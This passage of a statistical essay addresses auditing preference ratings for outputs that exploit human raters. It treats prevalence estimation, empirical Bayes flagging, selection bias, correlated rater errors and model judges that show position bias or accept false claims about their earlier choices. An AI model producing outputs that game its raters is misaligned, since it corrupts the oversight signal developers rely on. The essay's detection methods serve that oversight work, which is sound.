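For the psychologist this is about −0.43, which is no evidence of a signal. Higher criticism calculates the statistic at many levels of α and takes the largest value. When N is large, it detects signals wherever the best possible test can.

The boundaries are exact only as the number of scores approaches infinity. A later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), reports that for reasonably large collections the transition between success and failure is fairly narrow, though not sharp. Close to the detection boundary, however, detection can require enormous collections. In one case from the original paper, with β = 0.5 and r = 0.05, even with ten billion scores the expected excess from the signals was smaller than the typical maximum from pure noise.

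The theory also assumes that the searcher knows exactly how noise behaves, and the strength of the evidence can depend heavily on this assumption. The 2015 review applies higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in two types of leukaemia. When Donoho and Jin assumed normally distributed noise, they found that chance would produce a score as high as the observed one about once in 20,000 attempts. When they estimated the noise by shuffling the data, the figure rose to about once in 100. An auditor would need to know how often ordinary outputs shift, but would have no set of outputs known to be ordinary.

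These boundaries apply when the searcher measures every candidate with equal effort. Adaptive methods such as Distilled Sensing can localise much weaker signals. The boundaries therefore support the pool-only position most strongly when the auditor cannot collect more verdicts.

A list with many wrong entries can still be useful if nobody treats each entry as a finding. The 2015 review describes a classifier that learns from many features, only a few of which are informative. With β = 0.6 and r = 0.3, about half the features in the best selection for prediction are useless. When r is below 0.2 but still high enough for the classifier to succeed, almost all the features in the best selection are useless, because a stricter threshold would exclude too many informative ones.

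### Estimating the share of positive coins

An auditor may also want to know how many exploiting outputs there are. Lee and Valiant (2021), in *Uncertainty about Uncertainty*, study a similar problem from database checking. Paid workers judge whether a record contains an error, and their answers are sometimes wrong. The database owner wants to estimate the share of faulty records while paying for as few answers as possible.

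In their model, positive coins land heads with probability at least 1/2 + Δ, and negative coins with probability at most 1/2 − Δ. Coins of the same kind can have different biases. The aim is to estimate the share of positive coins, ρ, to within an error of ε. Lee and Valiant prove that this takes a number of flips of order

ρ / (ε²Δ²).

Some constant multiple of this number of flips is enough, and every method needs at least some smaller constant multiple, even if it chooses each flip after seeing all the earlier ones. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of flips needed, and so does halving Δ. The size of the collection does not appear in the formula because the estimate uses a random sample of coins, whereas a list of flags has to cover the whole collection.

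The auditor cannot manage with less data because a single coin contains so little information about the share of coins that are positive. Even knowing for certain that one coin is positive would hardly help the auditor decide whether that share is 2% or 2.5%.

Adaptive re-querying, the main tool of the case for flagging, is useful here too. If the number of flips per coin is fixed in advance, the cost rises by a factor of at least order log(1/ρ), provided ρ is at least ε². The logarithm is 3.9 when 2% of the coins are positive and 6.9 when 0.1% are. Lee and Valiant's Triangular Walk algorithm saves flips by abandoning unpromising coins early. In its basic form, for positive coins with a bias of at least 3/4 and negative ones with a bias of at most 1/4, it works as follows:

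1. Flip a coin repeatedly, and stop as soon as heads are no longer in the majority. Record 0 for that coin. If the first flip is tails, the coin is finished at once.
2. If heads stay in the majority until a set limit of n flips, record n/(2k − n), where k is the number of heads. The recorded value is never more than 4.
3. Average the recorded values over many coins to estimate ρ.

The algorithm wrongly abandons many positive coins. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the chance of stopping early is about one half. The value recorded in step 2 makes up for these losses. Suppose n is 20 and a coin gives 15 heads. By the ballot theorem, heads stay ahead throughout in exactly half of the possible orders of those flips. The coin therefore counts as 20/(30 − 20) = 2, once for itself and once for a similar coin that the algorithm abandoned.

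This is an advantage of estimating over flagging, because an estimate can correct for the average number of exploiting outputs that the auditor drops too soon without identifying them, while a list omits them. For coins with a smaller Δ, the algorithm replaces each flip with a majority vote over a block of flips. Lee and Valiant also give a more complex algorithm that achieves the optimal rate in all cases.

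The invented audit does not fit this model, which requires one kind of coin to land heads more than half the time and the other less than half. In the audit, exploiting outputs shift on 45% of probes and ordinary outputs on 15%, so both rates are below half. Majority votes over long blocks would make both kinds look like coins that almost always land tails, and the estimated share of exploiting outputs would approach zero. Lee and Valiant also construct an estimator for cases where the distribution of biases within each group is known, but to use it an auditor would first have to learn how often exploiting outputs shift.

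### One average, many possible prevalences

Without that knowledge, an average shift rate does not reveal prevalence, the share of outputs that are exploiting. If all outputs of a kind have the same shift rate, then

prevalence = (average rate − ordinary rate) / (exploiting rate − ordinary rate).

In the invented audit this is (15.6 − 15) / (45 − 15), or 2%. But an auditor who knows only the average cannot rule out any of the following populations.

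| Prevalence | Shift rate of ordinary outputs | Shift rate of exploiting outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.6% | – | 15.6% |
| 2% | 15% | 45% | 15.6% |
| 6% | 15% | 25% | 15.6% |
| 10% | 12% | 48% | 15.6% |

More verdicts would measure the average more precisely but would not help distinguish between these rows. More probes per output would help, because they reveal higher moments. If there were exactly two groups, each with a single shift rate, three moments would be enough in principle to determine both rates and the prevalence. But ordinary outputs do not share a single rate, because close comparisons shift more often than clear ones. Even a perfectly recovered distribution could therefore show a group of unstable outputs without showing whether they are exploiting outputs or close comparisons.

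## The case for using the pool estimate to judge each output

An auditor can use a pool estimate to interpret a single output's record of shifts. If the auditor knows roughly how common exploiting outputs are and how often each kind of output shifts, they can calculate the probability that an output with that record is exploiting. On this view, an audit should report that probability instead of a yes or no, and whoever uses the audit can decide how high it must be to justify removing or inspecting the output.

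Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes. It uses the audit's own data to set the prior, which is the probability, before anyone has probed an output, that the output is exploiting. Tian and colleagues suggest using the distributions their method recovers in this way.

### From the base rate to a probability

In the invented audit, 200 of the 10,000 outputs are exploiting, so the prior odds are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. Each shift multiplies the odds by 3 and each unchanged verdict multiplies them by about 0.65, as in the sequential test. After k shifts in n probes,

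odds that the output is exploiting = (1/49) × 3^k × 0.647^(n − k).

One shift in one probe gives odds of 3 to 49, a probability of about 6%. Three shifts in three probes give 27 to 49, or about 36%, and four in four give 81 to 49, or about 62%. If the auditor probes every output four times, the expected results are as follows.

| Shifts in 4 probes | Ordinary outputs | Exploiting outputs | Observed shift rate | Probability of exploiting | Expected shift rate on a new probe |
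|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,116 | 18 | 0% | 0.4% | 15.1% |
| 1 | 3,611 | 60 | 25% | 1.6% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 956 | 74 | 50% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| 3 | 112 | 40 | 75% | 26% | 22.9% |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 100% | 62% | 33.7% |

Of the outputs with three or more shifts in four probes, 71% are ordinary. A conventional significance test would still count that record as strong evidence that an output is not ordinary, because an ordinary output has only a 1.2% chance of producing it.

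The last column is an example of shrinkage, which moves each observed rate towards the pool's average of 15.6%. The shrinkage is strong because four probes provide little information. Tian and colleagues trace the idea to the statistician Charles Stein, who showed that shrinking many separate estimates towards their common average reduces their total expected error.

The probability that an output is ordinary, given its record, is its local false discovery rate. Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, writes it as

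fdr(z) = p₀ f₀(z) / f(z),

where z is the record, p₀ is the share of ordinary outputs, f₀(z) is how often ordinary outputs produce that record and f(z) is how often outputs in general do. For four shifts in four probes it is 38%. The error rate of a whole list is an average of these local rates, so it can make the weakest entries look better than they are. In a list of all outputs with three or more shifts, 71% of the entries are ordinary, but among those with exactly three the share is 74%.

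Klaus and Strimmer describe a common rule that accepts a case as a real signal if its local rate is below 20%, treats it as noise if the rate is above 80%, and leaves it undecided in between. Under this rule, four probes are never enough to flag an output in the invented audit. Outputs with three or four shifts remain undecided, and the rest count as ordinary. An output with five shifts in five probes would be flagged, because its local rate would be 17%.

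The cutoff depends on how bad a false flag is compared with missing an exploiting output. If it is λ times as bad, the auditor minimises expected loss by flagging outputs whose local rate is below 1/(1 + λ). A cutoff of 20% therefore suits an auditor who considers a false flag four times as bad as a miss.

These probabilities describe groups of outputs with the same record. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (2025) points out that if the truth about each case is fixed, the probability for a single case is 0 or 1. A figure of 62% means that about 62 of every 100 outputs with four shifts in four probes are exploiting.

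### A precedent in audits of employers

Economists have used this method to look for individual employers who discriminate. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2020) reanalyses experiments in which researchers sent fictitious job applications to real vacancies and randomly gave the applicants distinctively Black or white names. Each vacancy received only a few applications, much as each output in an audit receives only a few probes.

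One of these experiments covered 2,305 vacancies, with four applications to each. Kline and Walters fitted a model with two types of employer and estimated that about 17% discriminated against Black applicants. If an employer contacted both white applicants and neither Black applicant, the probability of discrimination rose from 17% to 62%. It rose to 79% if the rejected applicants also had the stronger applications. An auditor could likewise treat a shift as more suspicious when the original comparison was clear, since ordinary inconsistency is then less likely to explain it.

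Kline and Walters also asked what would happen if a regulator investigated every employer whose probability of discrimination exceeded 80%. With four applications per vacancy, the regulator would make almost no false accusations but would detect only a negligible share of the discriminators. With ten, it would detect about 7.5% of them and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2% of other employers. With four applications, a conventional significance test at the 1% level would lead to more investigations, but most would be mistaken because the test corresponds to a probability threshold of only 33%.

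The results depend heavily on the prior. Under the two-type model, an estimated 62% of employers that called back two white applicants and no Black ones were discriminating. Kline and Walters estimated that at least 85% were when they used a method that made fewer assumptions about the population.

The same is true of the invented audit. Different populations can share its average shift rate of 15.6%, and four shifts in four probes mean something different in each.

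| Prevalence | Ordinary and exploiting shift rates | Probability of exploiting after 4 shifts in 4 probes | Outputs with that record, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.6%, – | 0% | 6 |
| 2% | 15%, 45% | 62% | 13 |
| 6% | 15%, 25% | 33% | 7 |
| 10% | 12%, 48% | 97% | 55 |

The last column shows how the audit's own data can help identify the population. An auditor who finds 55 outputs with four shifts can rule out the first three populations, but one who finds eight cannot tell whether those outputs are probably exploiting or certainly ordinary. The second auditor can report a range of probabilities. Kline and Walters calculated the lowest probability of discrimination consistent with what they could learn about the population from their data, and found that a regulator who planned for the worst case would investigate only slightly fewer employers than one who trusted the two-type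 model.

The prior can also be less precise than it looks when the same raters judge many outputs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between two AI models using real safety ratings from 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, the difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.019 when the simulation ignored each rater's behaviour across conversations, but 0.045 when it included that behaviour. An auditor who treats every verdict as independent would overstate the evidence for the prior, and the probability for every output depends on that prior.

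### Why flagged outputs look worse than they are

About 166 outputs in the invented audit shift on at least three of their four probes. Their average observed shift rate is 77%, but if the auditor probed them all again, only about 24% of the new verdicts would shift. About 117 of the 166 are ordinary outputs that shifted this often by chance, and 48 are exploiting. Even the exploiting outputs shifted this often largely by chance, because their true shift rate is 45%.

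This is selection bias, which geneticists call the winner's curse. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) describes a correction for measurements with normally distributed noise. If z is a measurement in units of the noise and p(z) is the density of all the measurements at that value, the best estimate of the true value is

z + the slope of log p(z).

Among large measurements, higher values of z are rarer, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers them. The auditor can use the formula without knowing the distribution of true values. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* explains that the method corrects each genetic effect using the distribution of all the others. The formula does not apply directly to four yes-or-no probes, but the shrunken rates in the earlier table reflect the same kind of correction.

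Shrinkage works only if the prior is right. A more direct remedy is to confirm flags on fresh verdicts. The number of shifts in a set of probes depends on both the output's true shift rate and luck, so an auditor who picks the outputs with the most shifts will tend to pick ones that had bad luck as well as ones with high rates. That luck does not carry over to new probes if the new verdicts are independent of the old ones, so the average of the new probes is an unbiased estimate of the chosen outputs' shift rate, whatever rule the auditor used to choose them.

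That average has to exclude the original probes. If the auditor gave the 166 outputs four new probes each and averaged all eight, the result would be about 50%, still more than twice the true rate. The auditor should also collect a new reference verdict, in case the first was a slip.

Suppose the auditor gives each of the 166 outputs ten new probes and confirms those that shift on at least four. The confirmed list would contain about 35 exploiting outputs and 6 ordinary ones, a precision of 86%. Its recall would be only 18%, mainly because about 152 of the 200 exploiting outputs had two or fewer shifts in the first round and never reached the second.

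The auditor can also use fresh verdicts to test the prior. If the prior is correct, one new probe on each of the 166 outputs should produce about 39 shifts. If all the outputs were ordinary, the expected number would be 25. A result near 25 would suggest that the auditor had overestimated how many exploiting outputs there are, or how often they shift.

### Keeping the pool estimate unbiased

Adaptive re-querying can distort the pool estimate that provides the prior. Suppose the auditor probes all 10,000 outputs once and gives four more probes to each of the 1,560 that shift. If the auditor then averages the outputs' individual shift rates, the result is about 5.2%, a third of the true 15.6%.

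The average is too low because only outputs that shift on their first probe are probed again, so the extra probes correct only overestimates. An ordinary output that shifts on its first probe starts at 100%, and the extra probes bring it down to 32% on average. An output that does not shift stays at 0%, although its true rate is at least 15%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that, under a wide range of procedures that favour the options with the highest results so far, an option's average is too low if its number of observations depends on its earlier results.

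Pooling all the verdicts does not solve the problem, because the outputs that received extra probes are not typical. Exploiting outputs make up 2% of the whole collection but 5.8% of those that shifted once.

The simplest solution is to set aside a random sample, give every output in it the same number of probes regardless of the results, and calculate the pool estimate from that sample alone. With 1,000 outputs and four probes each, the standard error of the average shift rate is about 0.6 percentage points. Each output needs several probes because the prior depends on how shift rates vary across outputs as well as on their average. Nie and colleagues also consider using independent held-out data to reduce the bias, along with their own statistical correction.

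Alternatively, the auditor can choose outputs for re-probing with known probabilities and weight the results. The weighted shift rate is

(sum of yᵢ/πᵢ) / (sum of 1/πᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 if the follow-up probe of output i shifts and 0 if it does not, and πᵢ is the probability that the auditor selected that output. This is the Hájek estimator, which *Inference under unequal probability sampling with the Bayesian exponentially tilted empirical likelihood* applies to a yes-or-no outcome that is more common among the cases most likely to enter the sample.

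For example, the auditor could re-probe all 1,560 outputs that shifted and a random tenth of the 8,440 that did not. The first group would produce 261 new shifts on average and the second about 130. Each shift in the second group counts ten times because only a tenth of those outputs were re-probed, so the weighted rate is (261 + 1,299)/10,000, or 15.6%.

Without weights, the shift rate would be 16.3%, close to the weighted rate. Prevalence would change more, to 4.2%, since about 101 of the 2,404 re-probed outputs are exploiting. An auditor who used 4.2% as the prior and then counted the first probe again as evidence would give an output with shifts in all four probes a 78% probability of exploiting, instead of 62%.

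Weighting works only if every output has some chance of selection. It also makes the estimate less precise when a few results represent many outputs. The standard error in this example is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.36 for the first round of 10,000 probes.

### Classes of outputs

An auditor can also work between the level of the single output and the whole pool, by examining a class of outputs that share a feature, such as flattery or unusual length. Evidence adds up across the class even if no single output has enough probes to be flagged. The auditor can see which class an output belongs to, but has to infer whether the output is exploiting the raters.

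Suppose 400 of the 10,000 outputs flatter the user and 100 of these are exploiting. The remaining 100 exploiting outputs are among the other 9,600. With one probe per output, ratings shift for 22.5% of the flattering outputs and 15.3% of the others. The difference is more than three times its standard error, so the auditor can report that raters are less consistent about flattering answers without identifying any particular answer. A developer might then correct for flattery during training.

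An output's class can also give a more accurate prior for that output. The prior odds are 1 to 3 for a flattering output and 1 to 95 for any other.

| Record | One prior for all outputs | Flattering outputs | Other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 shift in 1 probe | 6% | 50% | 3% |
| 3 shifts in 3 probes | 36% | 90% | 22% |
| 4 shifts in 4 probes | 62% | 96% | 46% |

Efron's theorem gives the same result from the combined analysis. For cases with a given record, the local false discovery rate within a class equals the combined rate times the class's share of the ordinary cases, divided by its share of all cases. After one shift in one probe, the combined rate is 94.2%. Flattering outputs account for 45 of the 1,470 ordinary shifts and 90 of all 1,560 shifts, so the rate among flattering outputs is 0.942 × (45/1,470)/(90/1,560), or 50%.

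The formula is useful for small classes, because Efron considers it unreliable to analyze a class completely separately when it has fewer than a few hundred cases. To use the formula on a very small class, the auditor has to assume that the ordinary outputs in that class behave like ordinary outputs elsewhere.

In real data, classes can add a lot of information. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, graded 97 large US employers on how differently they treated Black and white applicants. When each grade depended only on the employer's own results and the overall distribution, the grades explained about 19% of the variation between employers. Taking each employer's industry into account raised this to 47%, and raised the expected correlation with the true ranking from 0.21 to 0.32. But an employer's grade then depended partly on how other companies in its industry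 behaved. Similarly, a flattering output could be suspected because of other flattering outputs, and half of the flattering outputs that shifted once would be ordinary.

A class that is too broad can hide the problem. Suppose the auditor combined the 400 flattering outputs with 3,600 long ones that are no more likely to be exploiting than the rest. The larger class would shift on 16.0% of probes, compared with 15.3% for the remaining outputs. This difference is slightly smaller than its standard error, so the auditor would probably miss the effect of flattery.

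A class can also look suspicious because its ordinary members are harder to judge. If 400 long answers contained no exploiting outputs but each shifted on 22.5% of probes, a single round of probes would give the same result as for the flattering class. An auditor who assumed the usual ordinary rate of 15% would wrongly conclude that a quarter of the long answers were exploiting. More probes can help distinguish the two classes. With four probes per output, about 28 of the flattering outputs would shift at least three times, compared with about 15 of the long ones.

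Efron found both kinds of problem in brain scans of six dyslexic children and six others, compared at 15,443 locations. A combined analysis flagged 198 locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. When he analysed the halves separately, he flagged 281 locations in the front and none in the back. But most of the original 198 lay in a narrow band where nearly all the measurements were higher than elsewhere, perhaps because of a bias in the scanner. When he compared 1,956 locations in that band with a baseline estimated from the band itself, none stood out.

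An auditor who tries many features and reports the class with the highest shift rate creates the same selection bias as one who picks individual outputs. The auditor should therefore choose the classes before looking at the shifts or confirm the result on fresh verdicts.

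## Whether repeating the question removes the noise in a verdict

The sequential test, the moment method and the probabilities calculated from an output's record of shifts all treat the probes of an output as independent coin flips. On that assumption, an auditor who finds a verdict too noisy can always collect more probes. But if probes share errors, later ones mostly repeat what earlier ones showed. The case for flagging therefore depends on how often raters contradict themselves and on whether their errors are independent. There is much more evidence about the first than the second.

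### How often raters contradict themselves

The three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is the most direct measurement of preference verdicts. Its ten participants preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. A rater who chose the favoured response 80% of the time on each occasion would produce the same 32% shift rate, which is about twice the rate for ordinary outputs in the invented audit. The standard error would be about 5 percentage points if the 75 comparisons were independent, but they came from only ten people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

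Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (20%) received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, and 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (36%) differed by that much.

These figures are not shift rates, because the researchers matched prompts by similarity and many of the pairs did not contain the same material. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other pairs, the rater may have had a good reason to give a different score. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but 43,933 pairs, the PRISM figure was 55%. The rate stayed between 54% and 55% whether the prompts were loosely similar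 or identical, which suggests that something other than the prompts, perhaps the responses, explains many of the differences in score.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were the same. Scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Eighteen of the 44 cases were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, about which few people have a real preference. These cases show how large a change can be but not how common changes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

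The PluriHarms ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers considered three of the pairs equivalent, and in the other four they expected raters to find one prompt more harmful than the other. On the three equivalent pairs, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 observations and by 15 or less in 70.8%.

| Subject of the equivalent prompts | Average harm rating of each wording | Raters who differed by over 30 points |
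|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the decision is debatable. In the Goldman Sachs pair, for example, one prompt is about which degrees senior executives usually hold and the other is about where the chief executive went to college.

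Random noise should leave the average ratings for the two reactor prompts close together. A gap of 15 points suggests that the wording itself influenced the raters, and collecting more ratings would not remove that bias.

Some judgments are much more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating changed by more than one point. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality, so an auditor should measure inconsistency on the kind of question the raters will answer.

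### Asking raters to confirm a verdict

Instead of repeating a comparison, an auditor could show raters their choice and ask them to confirm or explain it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides evidence that this is a weak check. The study adapts an experiment on choice blindness, a person's failure to notice that someone has replaced their choice with another option.

Fifty annotators each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For ten of the pairs, the annotator then saw a new page with only one of the two responses and was asked to justify the choice. In four of these ten cases, the page showed the response that the annotator had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

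In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), the annotators did not say that the answer shown was not their choice. In one case, an annotator had picked an answer that explained the name "morning star" by referring to Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% figure probably overstates how many people were fooled. Two AI models coded the justifications and counted a detection only if the annotator explicitly objected to the swap, so criticism of the displayed response was not enough. Some justifications described the response the annotator had originally chosen. Nine people who never objected during the task later described the manipulation in a questionnaire. For an audit, however, an annotator who notices a swap but doesn't mention it is as unhelpful as one who doesn't notice.

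Wu did not ask the annotators to compare the responses again, so the experiment does not provide a shift rate, but it shows that raters will often defend a verdict they never gave. Asking raters to confirm a verdict can also bias later probes. Wu cites earlier research in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced the choices they made afterwards. An auditor should therefore have raters repeat the comparison rather than confirm their earlier verdict.

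### Why repetition has a ceiling

A rater who repeats a first answer from memory provides no new evidence. For routine checks, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between the two ratings and preferably collecting the second in a different session. For research, they recommend waiting one to two weeks.

Even without memory, probes that share a rater or a paraphrase may share errors. Suppose m probes of an output each have variance s², and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average is then

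(s²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

For independent probes it would be s²/m. The correlated probes are therefore worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. This is their effective number. When r is 0.1, 36 probes are worth 8 and 100 are worth 9.2. As m grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so no number of probes is worth more than 10.

Here r is the correlation between the errors that remain after allowing for the output's own shift rate. An unstable output produces many shifts, which is the signal the auditor wants. The correlation becomes a problem when one rater is unusually unsteady about an output, or when one paraphrase misleads everyone who reads it. For an output with an average shift rate of 15%, an r of 0.1 means that individual raters' rates typically differ from that average by about 11 percentage points.

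In the invented audit, the sequential test needed about 23 independent probes on average to judge an exploiting output. As a rough guide, getting that much information would take about 42 probes when r is 0.02 and about 280 when r is 0.04. When r is above 0.043, no number of probes would be enough.

If the auditor ignores the correlation, the list of flags can be much less accurate than expected. Suppose that, for each ordinary output, one rater in ten shifts on 45% of probes and the others shift on about 12%. The average is still about 15%, and r is only about 0.08. If the auditor sends all the probes of an output to one randomly chosen rater, about 980 of the 9,800 ordinary outputs will go to a rater whose verdicts shift as often as they would on an exploiting output. The test will flag about 880 of these, though it was designed to produce only about 10 false flags. Precision falls from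 95% to about 17%.

Probes can also share a reference verdict, which may itself be a slip. For a rater who chooses A on 92% of occasions, sharing the reference is enough to create a correlation of 0.41 between probe results, so any number of probes gives no more information than about 2.4 independent ones. Using the majority of three verdicts as the reference reduces the correlation to 0.15 and raises the limit to about 7. Collecting a separate reference verdict for each probe avoids the problem.

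Auditors can also reduce the correlation between probes by spreading them across raters and paraphrases. Suppose that sharing a rater adds 0.05 to the correlation between two probes and sharing a paraphrase adds another 0.05. The value of 36 probes, each with its own reference verdict, then depends on how the auditor assigns them to raters and paraphrases.

| Arrangement of 36 probes | Effective number |
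|---|---|
| One rater, one paraphrase | 8 |
| One rater, six paraphrases, six times each | 12 |
| 36 raters, one paraphrase | 13 |
| Six raters, each judging the same six paraphrases | 24 |
| 36 raters, each judging a different paraphrase | 36 |

The last arrangement removes the ceiling, but it requires 36 sound paraphrases of each output that reaches this stage. Adding raters helps little if they all read the same flawed paraphrase.

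Correlation affects pool estimates too, but an auditor can tolerate more of it there than when flagging individual outputs, because each flag needs enough independent evidence about that output. If 50 raters each contribute 200 probes and any two probes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 probes give about as much information as 480 independent ones. The standard error of the pool's shift rate rises from 0.36 to about 1.7 percentage points. The auditor can still report a rate of roughly 16% and improve the estimate by recruiting more raters.

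### Showing each version to different raters

An auditor can prevent memory from affecting the results by never showing a rater the same output twice. Half of the raters see a pair in one order, and the other half see it in the reverse order. If the auditor assigns the order at random, the difference between the two groups' average verdicts is an unbiased estimate of the average effect of order.

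However, this design cannot show how many individuals would change their verdict. Suppose 60% of raters favour an output in the first order and 50% favour it in the second. Populations with different numbers of raters who would change their verdict could produce that same result.

| Raters who would favour the output | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| In both orders | 50% | 10% |
| Only in the first order | 10% | 50% |
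| Only in the second order | 0% | 40% |
| In neither order | 40% | 0% |
| **Share who would change** | **10%** | **90%** |

In the left-hand population, reversing the order changes the verdict of one rater in ten, always in the same direction. In the right-hand population, it changes the verdict of nine raters in ten, but most of the changes cancel out. Recruiting more raters would make the 60% and 50% estimates more precise, but the share of raters whose verdict changes could still be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

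If the two groups favour the output at rates p and q, the share of individuals who would change their verdict is at least the difference between p and q, and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. This range is narrow only when nearly everyone gives the same verdict. For example, if 95% favour the output in both orders, at most 10% would change their verdict.

Cancellation happened in practice with the two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app. Their average ratings were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, so a comparison of two separate groups would probably have found no effect of wording. But because the same people rated both prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues could see that 22.2% of them gave ratings that differed by more than 30 points.

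Showing each version to different raters is therefore a good way to estimate the average effect of order or wording across a pool. With several hundred raters per output, it could also show that approval of a particular output depends on how it is presented. It cannot provide the individual shifts that the sequential test counts. Ghafouri and colleagues include this design in their mid-level recommendations because it needs no extra ratings. Their most thorough option has each annotator rate both wordings, in sessions several days apart.

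### Whether model judges escape the ceiling

AI models can also judge outputs. They cost less than human raters, and earlier requests do not affect their answers unless the auditor includes them. However, repeating a request exactly may do little more than reproduce the first answer. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tests automated judges on political science data, one judge picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeated comparisons. Reversing the order of the options changed the winner in 8.8% of comparisons in one study and 8.5% in another. An auditor who only repeated the original request would have missed most of this instability.

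A majority vote over repeated verdicts can have the same bias as a single verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that on 21 of 29 questions, most of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts favoured the first response. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figure was 17 of 29, which could easily be chance.

Reversing the order of the options can show that an inconsistency is more than random noise. Independent noise around a stable preference changes the winner at most half the time. But if a judge ignores the content and picks the first position with probability q, the winner changes with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), reversal changed the winner in 55.4% of cases across a panel of models, too often for independent noise alone. Two of the models, Llama and Qwen, had rates below 50%, so the test cannot distinguish ordinary noise from a mild preference for one position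 in their verdicts.

Using several different models does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 language questions, each labeled by 100 people. Kohli treated the majority human label as correct and found an average correlation of 0.391 between the models' errors. By a formula Kohli takes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent number above about 2.6.

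All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On a separate test in which they chose between two responses, as raters do in preference data, the nine models were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

Kohli also tried changes that resemble probes. Rewording the instructions gave an effective number of 2.17, reversing the order of the labels gave 2.15, and making the models' answers more random gave 2.17. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Choosing models from different developers helped little, and in each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different developers.

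The judges' errors are correlated partly because some questions are hard for every judge. Kohli tested this by shuffling each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about them. The shuffling reduced the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty of this kind explains only a small part of the correlation.

Kohli estimated that groups of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, which corresponds to an r of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This range includes the 0.1 used above, but it describes a different quantity. Kohli drew the ten labels independently from all the human labels for each question, so the correlation reflects only that people find some questions harder than others. It does not measure how strongly one person's errors are correlated across repeated judgments of the same output.

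Newer models may have less correlated errors than those in Kohli's panel, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but models can still agree with one another much more than people do. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of systems that generate research ideas, used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges. They gave the same verdict 82.0% of the time, compared with 44.0% for human annotators. This does not prove that the models share errors, because they could both be right. The human annotators chose opposite sides only about 10% of the time, so most of their disagreements involved a tie.

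Models do not reliably confirm their own verdicts either. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this false claim when their original answer and reasoning were still visible. But when the original answer contained a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In a separate test, Wu correctly described the models' choices but urged them to reconsider, and the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time.

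### An experiment to measure the correlation

None of these studies measures the r that an audit of human raters needs. An auditor could measure it by having 40 raters judge the same 60 pairs of answers in four sessions, at least a week apart, with all earlier choices hidden. This would take 9,600 verdicts. The first and third sessions would use the original wording. In the second and fourth sessions, each rater would see one of six paraphrases of each pair, chosen at random.

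Comparing the second session with the first gives one probe for each rater and pair, and comparing the fourth with the third gives another. These two probes share a rater but not a reference verdict. The auditor records each probe as 1 for a shift and 0 for no shift, then subtracts the average shift rate for that pair of answers. Multiplying the results for two probes and averaging over many such products gives their covariance, and dividing by the variance gives the correlation. The auditor would calculate it separately for

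- probes by the same rater with different paraphrases,
- probes by different raters with the same paraphrase, and
- probes by different raters with different paraphrases.

The correlation in the last group is the baseline. Subtracting it from the same-rater correlation gives the part of r that comes from sharing a rater, and subtracting it from the same-paraphrase correlation gives the part that comes from sharing a paraphrase. With about 2,000 pairs of probes by the same rater, the standard error of the same-rater correlation would be roughly 0.02, small enough to distinguish an r of 0.1 from zero.

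The experiment should include some answers the auditor has written to exploit raters, since r may be different for those answers. The auditor could also ask half of the raters to return after two days instead of a week. If those raters shifted noticeably less often, memory would be a likely reason.

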